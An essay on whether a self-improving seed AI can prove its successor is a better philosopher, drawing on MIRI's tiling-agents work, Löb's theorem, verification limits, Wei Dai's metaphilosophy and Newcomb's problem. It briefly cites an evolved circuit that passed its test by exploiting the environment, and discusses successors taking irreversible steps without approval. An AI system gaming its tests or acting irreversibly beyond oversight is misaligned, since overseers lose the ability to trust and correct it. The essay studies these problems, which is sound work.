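# Can a Seed AI Prove That Its Successor Will Be Better at Philosophy?

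## What is a seed AI being asked to prove, and why would a test not do?

A seed AI is a computer system built to improve itself, either by rewriting its own program or by designing another system to replace it. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better designer, which could then do the same. Much of the writing on such systems is about whether their goals would survive this rewriting, but a related question is about their judgement. Suppose that a seed AI is a strong programmer and mathematician but a poor philosopher, and that it has designed a replacement that it expects to be better at philosophy. Can it prove this before it hands over control?

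Philosophy here means work on questions that have no agreed method of solution, such as what makes evidence good, what a probability is, and what is worth wanting. Philosophical competence is the ability to make progress on them. A machine that designs minds cannot avoid these questions, because any design builds in answers to some of them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example. People who understand the ideal rules for updating beliefs could ask a capable system to find faster approximations to them. It would be much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" before anyone had a solid grasp of probability theory, because there would be no standard for judging the answers, and finding that standard is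 most of the task.

### The vocabulary

The seed is the initial system, and the successor is whatever results from the rewrite. A seed that edits its own code still builds a successor, because the edited program is a new agent and the old one has to decide whether to run it.

A formal system, or theory, is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. Its axioms concern the whole numbers: zero is not one more than any number, addition and multiplication work in the familiar way, and anything that is true of zero, and true of the next number whenever it is true of one number, is true of them all. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a much stronger theory, whose axioms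 concern sets and suffice for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. ZF proves everything about numbers that PA proves, and more.

Arithmetic can express statements about AI systems because a program is a string of symbols, we can code any string as a number, and each step in a program's run then becomes a calculation on such numbers. For example, "This program halts on input 7" translates into a sentence of arithmetic that PA can prove if it is true.

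A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "PA proves a contradiction". But the enlarged theory proves that a program searching PA's theorems for a contradiction will eventually find one and halt, which never happens if PA is consistent. If a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves that a program never enters a certain state, then the program never does. A run that reached the state would be a finite calculation, so the theory could also prove that the program reaches it, which would be a contradiction. Claims that a program will eventually achieve something need more than consistency to guarantee them, and "the successor will make progress" looks like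 such a claim.

The last term is specification, the formal statement of what the successor must do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification is one sentence: for every input, the output contains the same items in ascending order. A proof of correctness shows only that the program meets its specification.

With these terms in hand, the seed's problem has three parts:

1. The seed has to state what "better at philosophy" means, precisely enough that a theorem can be about it.
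2. The seed needs a theory strong enough to prove that this particular successor meets the statement.
3. The seed may need the successor's own insight to do either. Writing the right specification may take philosophical progress that only the successor would make, and so may finding the axioms or the key idea of the proof.

A weaker reasoner can prove things about a stronger one without contradiction, even though the third part makes the task seem circular. People prove sorting programs correct, although no person can sort a million names in a second. The proof depends on how the program works, so nobody has to match its output. Much of the question is whether philosophy resembles sorting in this respect.

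### Trusting what one cannot predict

A seed AI cannot, in general, vet its successor by predicting everything it will do. Soares and Fallenstein explain that a seed able to check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know all the successor's choices, and then the successor "would not in any way be smarter". They credit the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named it the Vingean principle after Vernor Vinge, a writer who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee the behaviour of minds greater than their own. The seed can still make spot checks, because it can predict some of the successor's answers and recognise others as right once it sees them.

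So the seed has to reason about its successor in general terms. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses that name for such reasoning, and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make against Kasparov. They knew how it searched through the tree of possible continuations, and from this they drew a well-founded belief that it was trying to win and was good at it. In a formal treatment, Arbital adds, the parent mentions the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. It does not assert "the successor will move the bishop". It asserts something like "for every action the successor takes, the successor has first proved that the action serves the goal". (The parent would then like to conclude that every such action does serve the goal, and Löb's theorem, a result of 1955 about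 what theories can prove of their own proofs, blocks that step when parent and successor use the same theory.)

MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares on Vingean reflection, identifies expected utility maximisation, the standard model of a rational agent, as a framework that fails to respect the principle. An agent in that framework picks the action with the best average outcome, and is usually assumed to know everything that follows from what it knows, including its own future choices. The paper instead studies agents that use formal proofs, because they are the best available model of abstract reasoning, though it does not predict that real systems will work this way.

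Deep Blue was an easy case because chess has an exact definition of winning, which gave its programmers half of their specification before they began, and because they already had the idea of a game tree. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this idea was once far from obvious. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move, whereas each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last. Claude Shannon described the solution in terms of trees and backtracking in 1950. Poe's essay was in many ways sophisticated for its time, but he lacked the concept that makes abstract confidence in a chess machine possible, and more careful reasoning with the concepts he had would not have supplied it. A seed AI with a poor grasp of philosophy could likewise lack the concepts it needs for abstract confidence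 in its successor.

### Why testing seems to fall short

Deep Blue's team could also test the machine by having it play. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, they improved it. Why shouldn't a seed AI do the same, building its successor, giving it some problems, and keeping it if it does well?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post that presented a draft paper with Herreshoff and drew a long discussion, contains the best-known answer. Yudkowsky disclaims any search for absolute safety. The concern is with risks that recur. If every self-modification carries its own separate chance of catastrophe, then a long series of modifications multiplies the exposure, and a method that looks very reliable for one step may be hopeless for the series. Writing p for the risk at each step and n for the number of steps, the chance of getting through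 without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. For the billion successive modifications that come up in the discussion, the figures are these:

| Risk at each step | Chance of no failure in a billion steps |
|---|---|
| One in a million | Effectively zero |
| One in a billion | About 37% |
| One in 100 billion | About 99% |
| One in a trillion | About 99.9% |

In MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein, who co-wrote the agenda above, says the condition in the third row is sufficient for 99% success.

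Tests need a great many trials to establish such figures. By a statistician's rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 100 billion, a seed would need some 300 billion trials without a failure for each modification. One participant in the *Tiling Agents* discussion objected that statistical methods can give confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ samples, for instance that two averages differ by at most 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, supports this point. About 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 at that level of confidence. But the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.01, and that margin is a billion times too wide when the rate that matters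 is one in 100 billion.

The reply in the discussion instead challenged the assumptions behind the test. A statistical guarantee holds only if the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet later, and at these levels of confidence even a slight mismatch invalidates it. Fallenstein makes the same point in the MIRI interview. The seed must determine whether a rewrite it is considering now will turn out well once its descendants are far more intelligent and have spread beyond the solar system, and it cannot simulate that with its current resources. Soares and Fallenstein also cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), in which an evolutionary search tasked with producing an oscillator turned circuit-board tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The device passed the test but would presumably have stopped oscillating in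 a room without computers.

Yudkowsky's argument for proof rests more on how the risk of error accumulates than on any claim that proofs are certain. Suppose a seed AI approves each modification by proving in ZF that it is acceptable. If ZF's axioms are true, every theorem proved from them is true. A 1% doubt about the axioms therefore applies once to the whole series, and the chance that a billion theorems all hold is still 99%. A test with a 1% error rate, used a billion times, would almost certainly let a bad modification through. Yudkowsky limits the claim to modifications that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals, and to early stages, when the rewriting happens inside the orderly environment of a computer chip.

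### Replies to the compounding argument

A participant in the same discussion asked why a seed AI would need a billion rewrites, since humans became intelligent without editing their own brains a billion times. The reply was that humans are therefore no evidence that ordinary careful reasoning is good enough for a billion edits. That is fair, but it does not show that a seed has to make that many. A seed might produce a better philosopher in ten rewrites, and if each carried a 1% risk, the chance of no failure would be about 90%. Compounding risk is therefore a weak argument against testing when the series is so short. The remaining argument is that it is hard to observe in a test what one wants to know, and for philosophical competence that difficulty is severe enough by itself to make the case against testing.

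Another reply is that the series may be long, but the risk doesn't stay constant. If the risks run 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, their sum is 0.0111..., so the total chance of failure is under 2% however long the series continues. The rejoinder was to ask what would make the risks fall. One natural answer is that each successor judges modifications better than its parent did. That may well be true, but it depends on the early steps having gone well, and those steps carry nearly all the risk, and the weakest judges in the series have to approve them. The answer is even more awkward for philosophical competence, because it is close to what the seed set out to prove.

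Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning at Stanford, proposed a more general tool, the martingale. This is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Steinhardt suggested that a self-modifying system could tie its risks together so that a step away from failure balances every step towards it. One could then bound the chance of failure over very long periods, even though each step involves some randomness.

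Fallenstein worked out what this would amount to. Let X(t) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things stand at time t, such that catastrophe occurs exactly when X reaches 0, and once there it stays there. Suppose the system acts so that X never falls in expectation:

E[X(u) | what is known at t] ≥ X(t), for every later time u.

Since X is never more than 1, its expected value at u cannot exceed the probability that it is above 0 at u. Putting the two inequalities together,

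P(X(u) > 0 | what is known at t) ≥ X(t).

A system that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never meeting catastrophe. Fallenstein called such a process a supermartingale, but Steinhardt corrected the term to submartingale, which means a quantity that tends upwards.

Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the aim. The aim is a positive probability that no failure ever occurs, and the condition on X describes a system that has one without showing how to build it. Some algebra supports the objection. Suppose that at some step X either drops to 0, with probability p, or rises to a new value. To keep the expectation from falling, the new value must be at least X/(1 − p). Starting from 0.99, a step with a 0.5% risk must therefore raise X to about 0.995 if it succeeds. But X cannot exceed 1, so a system that starts at 0.99 can have at most a 1% total probability of failure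 over all its steps. In this simple case, the martingale condition amounts to requiring that the risks have a small enough sum.

Steinhardt accepted that the idea might "just" be a rephrasing but thought the rephrasing worth having. It suggests taking a risk only when one expects to gain information that will lower later risks by as much, and tracking both in a single quantity. This is more flexible than a flat limit on each step, as Fallenstein conceded in the MIRI interview while insisting that most steps would still need extremely high confidence. The rule also requires probabilities that the system has reason to believe are well calibrated, so that things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A seed AI can check its calibration on whether programs crash, but it has no comparable record on whether a new way of thinking about ethics or evidence is an improvement. If it could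 score such a record, it would already have a specification of improvement.

Proof does not automatically avoid these problems. The people who argued for it in 2013 said they did not expect a real system to prove that its actions would turn out well, and Fallenstein called the proof-based agent a toy model. They defended the weaker view that some component of a self-improving system would need something like proof for its most dangerous decisions. Researchers have designed both systems that improve themselves by testing and systems that rewrite themselves only after finding a proof. The best known of the proof-based designs is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003.

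### What a proof leaves in doubt

The axioms are open to some doubt. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky wrote that if a system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. Consistency is enough for proofs that a program never does something, but a proof that it eventually will do something needs sound axioms. For example, the theory that wrongly proves there is a contradiction in PA is itself consistent. Few mathematicians worry about PA or ZF, but a theorem about philosophical competence might need less familiar axioms, which could be open to considerable doubt.

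People also make mistakes in proofs. MIRI cites a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Mechanical checking removes most of this risk, but it requires trusting the checker.

A theorem about a program describes an ideal computer, but a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a real one. Fallenstein's answer is to prove the property for ideal hardware, or for hardware with a limited error rate, and then use error correction and ordinary probability to make it very likely that the real machine behaves the same way. This brings back a separate risk at every step, which proof was supposed to avoid, but engineers know how to measure and reduce this kind of risk. Getting from the ideal to the real is harder when the claim concerns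 the world outside the chip. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of the hope for guaranteed safety, argues that engineers treat forecasts about physical systems as estimates, and that an estimate is much weaker than the guarantee some advocates have in mind.

The specification matters most for the seed. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring large numbers. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it far more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it did not cover that attacker. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) describes a larger case of the same problem. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extracted secrets from computers by measuring how long certain operations took, but the usual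 formal descriptions of what programs do left out time. CRA recommends including time in those descriptions and proving properties of software and hardware together.

People could apply that remedy because they could see, after the attacks, what the specification lacked. Errors in a specification also do not vary from step to step, which is the same feature that makes proof attractive in a long series. If the seed proves that each successor meets the wrong standard, every proof can be valid while every successor is wrong in the same way. MIRI judged that specifying what it means for an AI to be friendly to human interests would be much harder than specifying security, because it takes "a heavy dose of philosophy", and people are bad at philosophy. A specification of philosophical competence is almost entirely philosophy, and the seed that has to write it is, by hypothesis, a poor philosopher.

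## What would "better at philosophy" mean in a theorem?

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification expresses what anyone wanted. Suppose a programmer specifies sorting as "the output is in ascending order" and forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. A careful reader would notice the mistake, because people know what sorting is.

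The seed cannot avoid this judgement by proving that its specification is right. It could prove the specification equivalent to another formal statement, but then it would have to judge that statement. Eventually it has to compare a formal statement with an idea that nobody has formalised.

People have occasionally done this very well. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed formal definitions of what it is to compute something by following rules. The definitions looked different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and Turing's analysis of a person calculating with pencil and paper persuaded nearly everyone that they matched the informal idea. People still call this match the Church–Turing thesis because no theorem establishes it. Finding the definitions was philosophical progress, and later theorems about what computers can and cannot do depend on them.

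Nobody has done the same for philosophical competence. Philosophers have no agreed test of success on which to base a definition. So the seed may have to make philosophical progress before it has any statement to prove.

### Dai's three designs

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, divided possible AI designs by where the AI's philosophy comes from. Dai had in mind an AI that would shape the whole future. It would need to know what is valuable, which seems to depend on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. It would also need sound views on decisions, evidence and the foundations of mathematics, so almost all of philosophy is relevant.

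In what Dai calls normative AI, the builders solve all the philosophical problems themselves and code in the solutions. Human philosophers have made slow progress on many of these problems over decades or centuries. The builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI could meet until the end of the universe. Dai worries that they would miss some, even though they can foresee others, such as what an agent should do when it can be copied, or what happens to its goals when it revises its whole picture of what the world is made of.

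Black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers as a component, and the builders never find out what "doing philosophy" consists of. Dai objects that something one doesn't understand is hard to test or debug. In some versions the AI must also become enormously powerful before it can consult the philosophers, so nobody could test the arrangement safely, and it is unclear what would prevent a disaster in the meantime.

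A participant in the discussion answered that the box contains people and no AI. Its builders could test it in the usual way once they knew how to emulate brains, and they could test separately, on simpler boxes, whether the AI cares about a program's output. Dai conceded having misread the proposal but argued that cruder brain-like AI would probably arrive before accurate emulations of people. That is a serious practical objection, but it does not refute the idea itself.

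White-box metaphilosophical AI requires its builders to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, since so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was too hard for humans. But Dai also saw no progress and no clear hint of how to proceed, and was not optimistic.

### What the algorithm would have to capture

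Dai returned to the white-box design in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which links philosophy's lack of an established method to a known weakness of machine learning. A trained system tends to extrapolate essentially at random on inputs unlike its training data. People sometimes notice that a question is unfamiliar, such as whether insects matter morally, then feel confused and start to reason about it.

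This kind of reasoning may work on any problem, but it is very slow. Dai thinks this is why people used philosophy to work out the methods of science, and then applied those methods, instead of using philosophy to settle scientific questions one by one. Metaphilosophy is an attempt to do the same for philosophy itself.

Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute. In mathematics, "this is a theorem" means "there is a proof that passes a simple check". A philosophical argument succeeds only if every objection has a reply, every objection to that reply has a further reply, and so on. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical problem.

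Another comparison is with Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine. An ordinary machine prints its answer and halts. A general Turing machine may go on revising its output forever, and it solves a problem if it makes only finitely many revisions and the last output is correct. For example, to decide whether a program ever halts, the machine prints "no", starts running the program, and changes the "no" to "yes" if the program halts. It revises its answer at most once and always ends up right, although no machine that has to stop with a final answer can get every question of this kind right. However, someone who sees a "no" cannot in general tell whether it is final. Dai thinks philosophy is much like this, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments come in and never know that they have reached the final answer.

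Dai also offers a rough model of what philosophers do. They propose ideas and arguments and evaluate them, and what they have heard so far changes how they will propose and evaluate in future. Dai sees no way to be confident that it is safe to train a system to imitate the evaluation and then search for the arguments that the system scores highest. This approach leaves out the proposing, for which there is little training data, and the gradual change in the philosopher, which nobody can observe directly.

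One commenter asked how anyone would know they had solved metaphilosophy. The commenter suggested building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against held-out examples of human reasoning. Dai wants to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as people now understand what mathematicians and scientists do. A model checked only by tests could fail on entire classes of philosophical problem that nobody has yet realised exist.

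Dai's aim has changed little since then, but Dai seems less hopeful of reaching it soon. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported making little progress alone and finding virtually nobody else working on the problem. One acquaintance in AI safety was fairly sure they had a method for making AIs philosophically competent, but had been too busy to publish it. In later comments on the EA Forum, Dai argued for pausing AI development and using the time, among other things, to try to solve metaphilosophy or otherwise improve AIs' philosophical competence.

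Dai raises a newer worry in a reply to Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). People disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong, so the builders of an AI seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, mistakes included. Dai finds neither option acceptable. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai was still discussing whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future.

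### Matching a list of answers

There are at least four ways to write the seed's theorem. Three correspond roughly to Dai's designs, and the fourth replaces philosophical questions with questions that have checkable answers. Below, S is the successor and S(q) is its answer to question q.

The simplest specification is a list of questions q₁, ..., qₙ with approved answers a₁, ..., aₙ. The theorem is:

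For every i from 1 to n, S(qᵢ) = aᵢ.

If this is true, a seed can prove it today in Peano arithmetic by running the successor on each question and writing down the steps. But the theorem is too easy, because a lookup table that contains the n answers meets the specification and can do nothing else. The theorem shows philosophical competence only if we assume that the listed answers are right and that a system which gives them will also do well on other questions. Whoever writes the list must already have the answers, so the theorem cannot show that the successor will find new ones.

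It may be easier to agree on mistakes. Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that philosophers now plausibly know that logical positivism is false. This was the view that a statement is meaningless unless experience or logic can verify it, and serious philosophers once held it. A seed could then aim for a different theorem:

For every question q, S(q) contains none of the listed errors.

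This property covers infinitely many questions, and a seed can still prove it if the successor filters every answer to delete the offending sentences. But a successor that never answers anything also has the property, and so does one that expresses the same errors in other words. Approved answers can also turn out to be wrong. Someone who listed them in Vienna in 1930 might well have included positivism, which philosophers have since largely abandoned.

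### Following a listed procedure

The seed could instead specify how the successor should reason. Let P be a formal description of the steps that the method allows. The theorem is:

For every question q and time t, P allows the step that S takes at time t while working on q.

Software engineers already prove theorems of this kind, for instance that the code of an operating system's core follows an abstract description of it. Parts of philosophy are starting to take a form that such a theorem could cover. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, an AI system for philosophy that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. In the working prototype, each argument comes with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Arguments that have a formal version are checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A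 seed could plausibly prove that a successor of this type never labels a conclusion "deduced from these premises" unless Lean has accepted the deduction.

That would be a real guarantee, but a limited one. Carlsmith illustrates how philosophers work with the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it, yet most people deny that she knows the time. Lean would accept the argument from the definition to the conclusion that she does know it, and also the argument from the judgement that she doesn't to the conclusion that the definition is wrong. Both arguments are valid, so a procedure for choosing between them needs a rule for weighing general principles against judgements about cases.

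The usual proposal is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together as well as possible. Carlsmith points out that philosophers can still differ over which fit to endorse. A commenter on the essay suspected that defining the philosophy AIs are supposed to do in terms of reflective equilibrium would be a philosophical mistake, and cited published critics of the method. Whoever writes P has to take a side on whether the definition should include it.

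A more ambitious attempt, AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, treats philosophical reasoning as the set of algorithms by which people find valid ways of breaking a subject down into higher-level concepts, and requires those concepts to be compact and comprehensive. One can measure compactness, for example by counting the bits in a description, and a seed could prove that its successor's description of some data is shorter than its own. We would then have to assume that better philosophy gives shorter descriptions. This is plausible for the concept of a game tree, which made it possible to conceive of chess machines, but it is much harder to see how a shorter description would help us decide whether people may use pigs in medical experiments.

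The philosopher Timothy Williamson has offered explicit rules of method: prefer precision to depth, build formal models where possible, and accept constraints from other disciplines. The abstract of a 2025 talk, *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*, treats this as one fruitful way of doing philosophy among others. Any theorem about P assumes that P is a good way to do philosophy, and philosophers disagree about that much as they disagree about other philosophical questions.

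### Agreeing with an idealised judge

If nobody can describe the method, the seed can point to someone who has it. Let J(q) be the answer that a certain judge would give to question q, where the judge might be ten named philosophers after a thousand years of undisturbed discussion. The theorem is:

For every question q, S(q) = J(q).

With exact simulations of the philosophers, J would be a program, and J(q) would be a definite mathematical fact even if nobody could compute it in practice. The theorem is trivial to prove for a successor that runs J and copies its answer, but that successor would take a thousand simulated years over each question. For a faster successor, the seed must prove that the shortcuts never change the answer. Programmers prove this for ordinary programs when they understand why the shortcut works, but nobody has a program for J or can explain which parts of a philosopher's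 thinking are safe to skip.

Dai's comparison with general Turing machines raises a further difficulty. Suppose the judge has no deadline, and J(q) is the answer it finally settles on. Such a judge could settle on the right answer to every question about whether a program halts. A successor that always stops with a final answer cannot match it on all of them, however intelligent it is. The seed could impose a deadline of, say, 1,000 years, but then the theorem would only be about the judge's answer at that point, which the judge might have corrected with more time.

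The wording of the question matters too. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell that a person would answer a question differently depending on how the AI presents it. For such questions, J(q) has no definite value until somebody chooses a presentation. Choosing well requires knowing which presentations would be manipulative, which is itself a philosophical question.

The commenter who proposed checking models against each other meant a looser kind of agreement, in which the models need only find one another's answers acceptable and not disastrous. The theorem would then be that J never rejects S(q). This allows for reasonable differences of opinion, but a successor that offers only cautious platitudes might satisfy it, and the theorem would not show that the successor is better. Either version also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right, or at least worth following. If different people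 would reach different conclusions on reflection, we have to ask whose philosophy is meant, which Carlsmith compares to asking whom an aligned AI is aligned with.

### Beating the seed on checkable questions

The remaining option is to compare the successor with the seed where comparison is easy. Let V be a class of questions for which a program C can check any proposed answer, such as mathematical problems where the answer has to include a formal proof. The theorem has two parts:

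For every q in V, if C accepts the seed's answer, then C accepts S(q).

For at least one q in V, C accepts S(q) and rejects the seed's answer.

A seed can prove this today by building a successor that first tries the seed's own method and submits the answer to C. If C rejects it, the successor tries a second method for a fixed time and submits that answer instead. The successor can never do worse than the seed by this measure, so to complete the proof the seed needs only one question on which only the second method succeeds. Forecasts also have checkable answers, but a proof made in advance cannot cover them, because future events cannot be derived from arithmetic.

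This assumes that gains on checkable questions carry over to the others. The researcher Carl Shulman relies on the same assumption in his plan for choosing among AIs with different ways of reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog finds the plan promising but admits that it could fail, because reaching the right answer in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. The gains of the successor just described don't carry over, because it improves only by consulting C, and there is no C to consult outside V. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect it to be a better philosopher than the seed.

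### Can the seed do without a specification?

Some people think philosophical competence will come with general intelligence, so nobody needs to define it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and thinks getting them to do it is the harder problem. Part of the case for expecting this competence is nearly true by definition, since a system that is better than people at everything is better at philosophy. That part doesn't help the seed, because it would first have to show that its successor is better at everything, including philosophy.

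Bentham's Bulldog makes a more substantial argument from evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, not for having correct views on the nature of time, yet it produced a general ability to reason that lets people know some philosophical truths. Training for intelligence might do the same for machines. But reasoning could also simply make a system's beliefs more coherent, in which case a system that starts from wrong beliefs may stay wrong. Bentham's Bulldog thinks either outcome is possible, and gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

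Williamson's view of philosophy also gives some reason for optimism. He holds that philosophy is one more science, and that its methods differ from those of the other sciences no more than the other sciences' methods differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) infers that, if he is right, AIs able to automate the natural and formal sciences could automate philosophy too. Philosophical progress would be incremental, so many copies of an AI could work on it in parallel. The post nonetheless concludes that Dai, who doubts that the same methods would work equally well for philosophy, is more likely to be right.

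Someone replying to the post asks why, in that case, philosophy has nothing like the formal accounts other fields have. Mathematics has logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, a rule that predicts data by considering every program that could have produced them and giving more weight to the shorter ones. Both are imperfect, but a specification could start from either. It is a good question, but the lack of a formal account shows only that people understand philosophy less well than those fields. A system can be good at something nobody has formalised, just as people can.

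Strohmaier (2026) predicts in *AI for Philosophy* that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research, which may well be right. But to use this forecast in a proof, the seed would need an axiom like "any system with these general abilities is a good philosopher", and it would have to define "good philosopher" to state it.

A more radical view is that there is no correct method to specify. One participant in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought it plausible that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people make it up from their assumptions and surroundings. They allowed that something universal might turn up, as it did for computation. Dai called the sceptical view "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. Carlsmith is also sympathetic to it, especially about ethics. There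 may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the pigs, but people may still care that an AI extends it their way.

This would make the theorem easier in one respect, because the seed would have to assume only that its builders would endorse P or J, not that P or J leads to the truth. But builders disagree, and someone has to choose. Another participant argued that scepticism therefore makes the work more urgent, since people should settle which approaches they endorse before handing decisions to agents smarter than themselves.

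The sceptical view is also unlikely to hold for all of philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog points out that whether God exists does not depend on anyone's attitudes. And a seed that relied on scepticism to simplify its theorem would already have taken a position in metaphilosophy, which a poor philosopher is poorly equipped to do.

Carlsmith thinks people do not have to solve all these questions before they build advanced AI, or even know what procedure would solve them. They need to take the next few steps well. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and most of the mistakes are not permanent. An AI that is unsure can often ask. Dai demanded so much in 2013 because the AI under consideration would take over the universe and might be stuck with its mistakes for eternity. The demands on a successor that people can still correct can be much lighter.

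That seems right, and it shortens the specification a lot, but what remains is difficult. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, where the theorem might be "S never manipulates the person it is talking to". Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is unclear whether emotional rhetoric does, and Carlsmith thinks the concept is still poorly understood. A very capable AI would constantly meet cases unlike any that people have dealt with, and it could not always ask people about them, because its phrasing of the question might itself be manipulative.

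Dai doubts that the available tools are good enough even for this more limited task. Human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive, and there is no trustworthy ground truth to check them against. If AIs overtake people at most things but lag in philosophy, it may then be too late to stop. Dai later added one narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications. Dai expects AIs to lack this ability too by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to instil than philosophical competence.

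A seed could try to write that into its specification by requiring the successor to take no irreversible step that depends on a philosophical question it cannot handle. One could define "takes no irreversible step without approval" fairly precisely, at least for actions inside a computer. It is harder to define which questions the successor cannot handle, because a poor philosopher may not notice that a question is philosophical.

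## Can a seed with a mistaken view approve a successor that corrects it?

A seed may hold a mistaken philosophical view and use it to judge which successors are better. It can then reason correctly from that view and still pick the wrong successor. The clearest case is decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions. Every seed needs some theory of choice, since it has to choose a successor.

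### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this problem in 1969, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the following version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has been right 99% of the time, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

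As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts, Nozick found two arguments that both seem valid and that lead to opposite choices. Each corresponds to a theory of choice. Under evidential decision theory, an action is worth whatever you should expect to get on learning that you had taken it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

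Under causal decision theory, an action is worth what it would cause, and taking a box does not change what is already inside. If p is the chance that the million is there, taking only the box that may hold it is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

With these sums, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for the evidential calculation to favour taking one box. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an AI system's own programmers could be such predictors, because they know how it works.

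### What the causal seed builds

Suppose a seed follows causal decision theory, wants only money, and expects its successor to face Newcomb's problem. Which successor it should build depends on when the predictor makes her prediction.

If she will scan the successor tomorrow, the seed's choice of design today is one of the causes of her prediction. If she scanned the seed yesterday, and worked out from its code what kind of successor it would build, the contents of the box are out of the seed's reach. By the seed's causal reckoning, the two designs are worth:

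| | She will scan the successor | She has already scanned the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Successor takes one box | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Successor takes both | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

So the seed builds a successor that takes one box after a late scan and both boxes after an early one. Soares and Fallenstein show that any causal agent that can rewrite itself at some moment will build an agent that forever does what would have been best according to the causal picture at that moment. If the rewrite happens at noon, the successor will take one box from a predictor who made her scan at 12:01 and both from one who made it at 11:59, even though the boxes look the same. In the 11:59 case it will usually leave with $1,000, because a predictor who has the seed's code can foresee that the successor will take both boxes.

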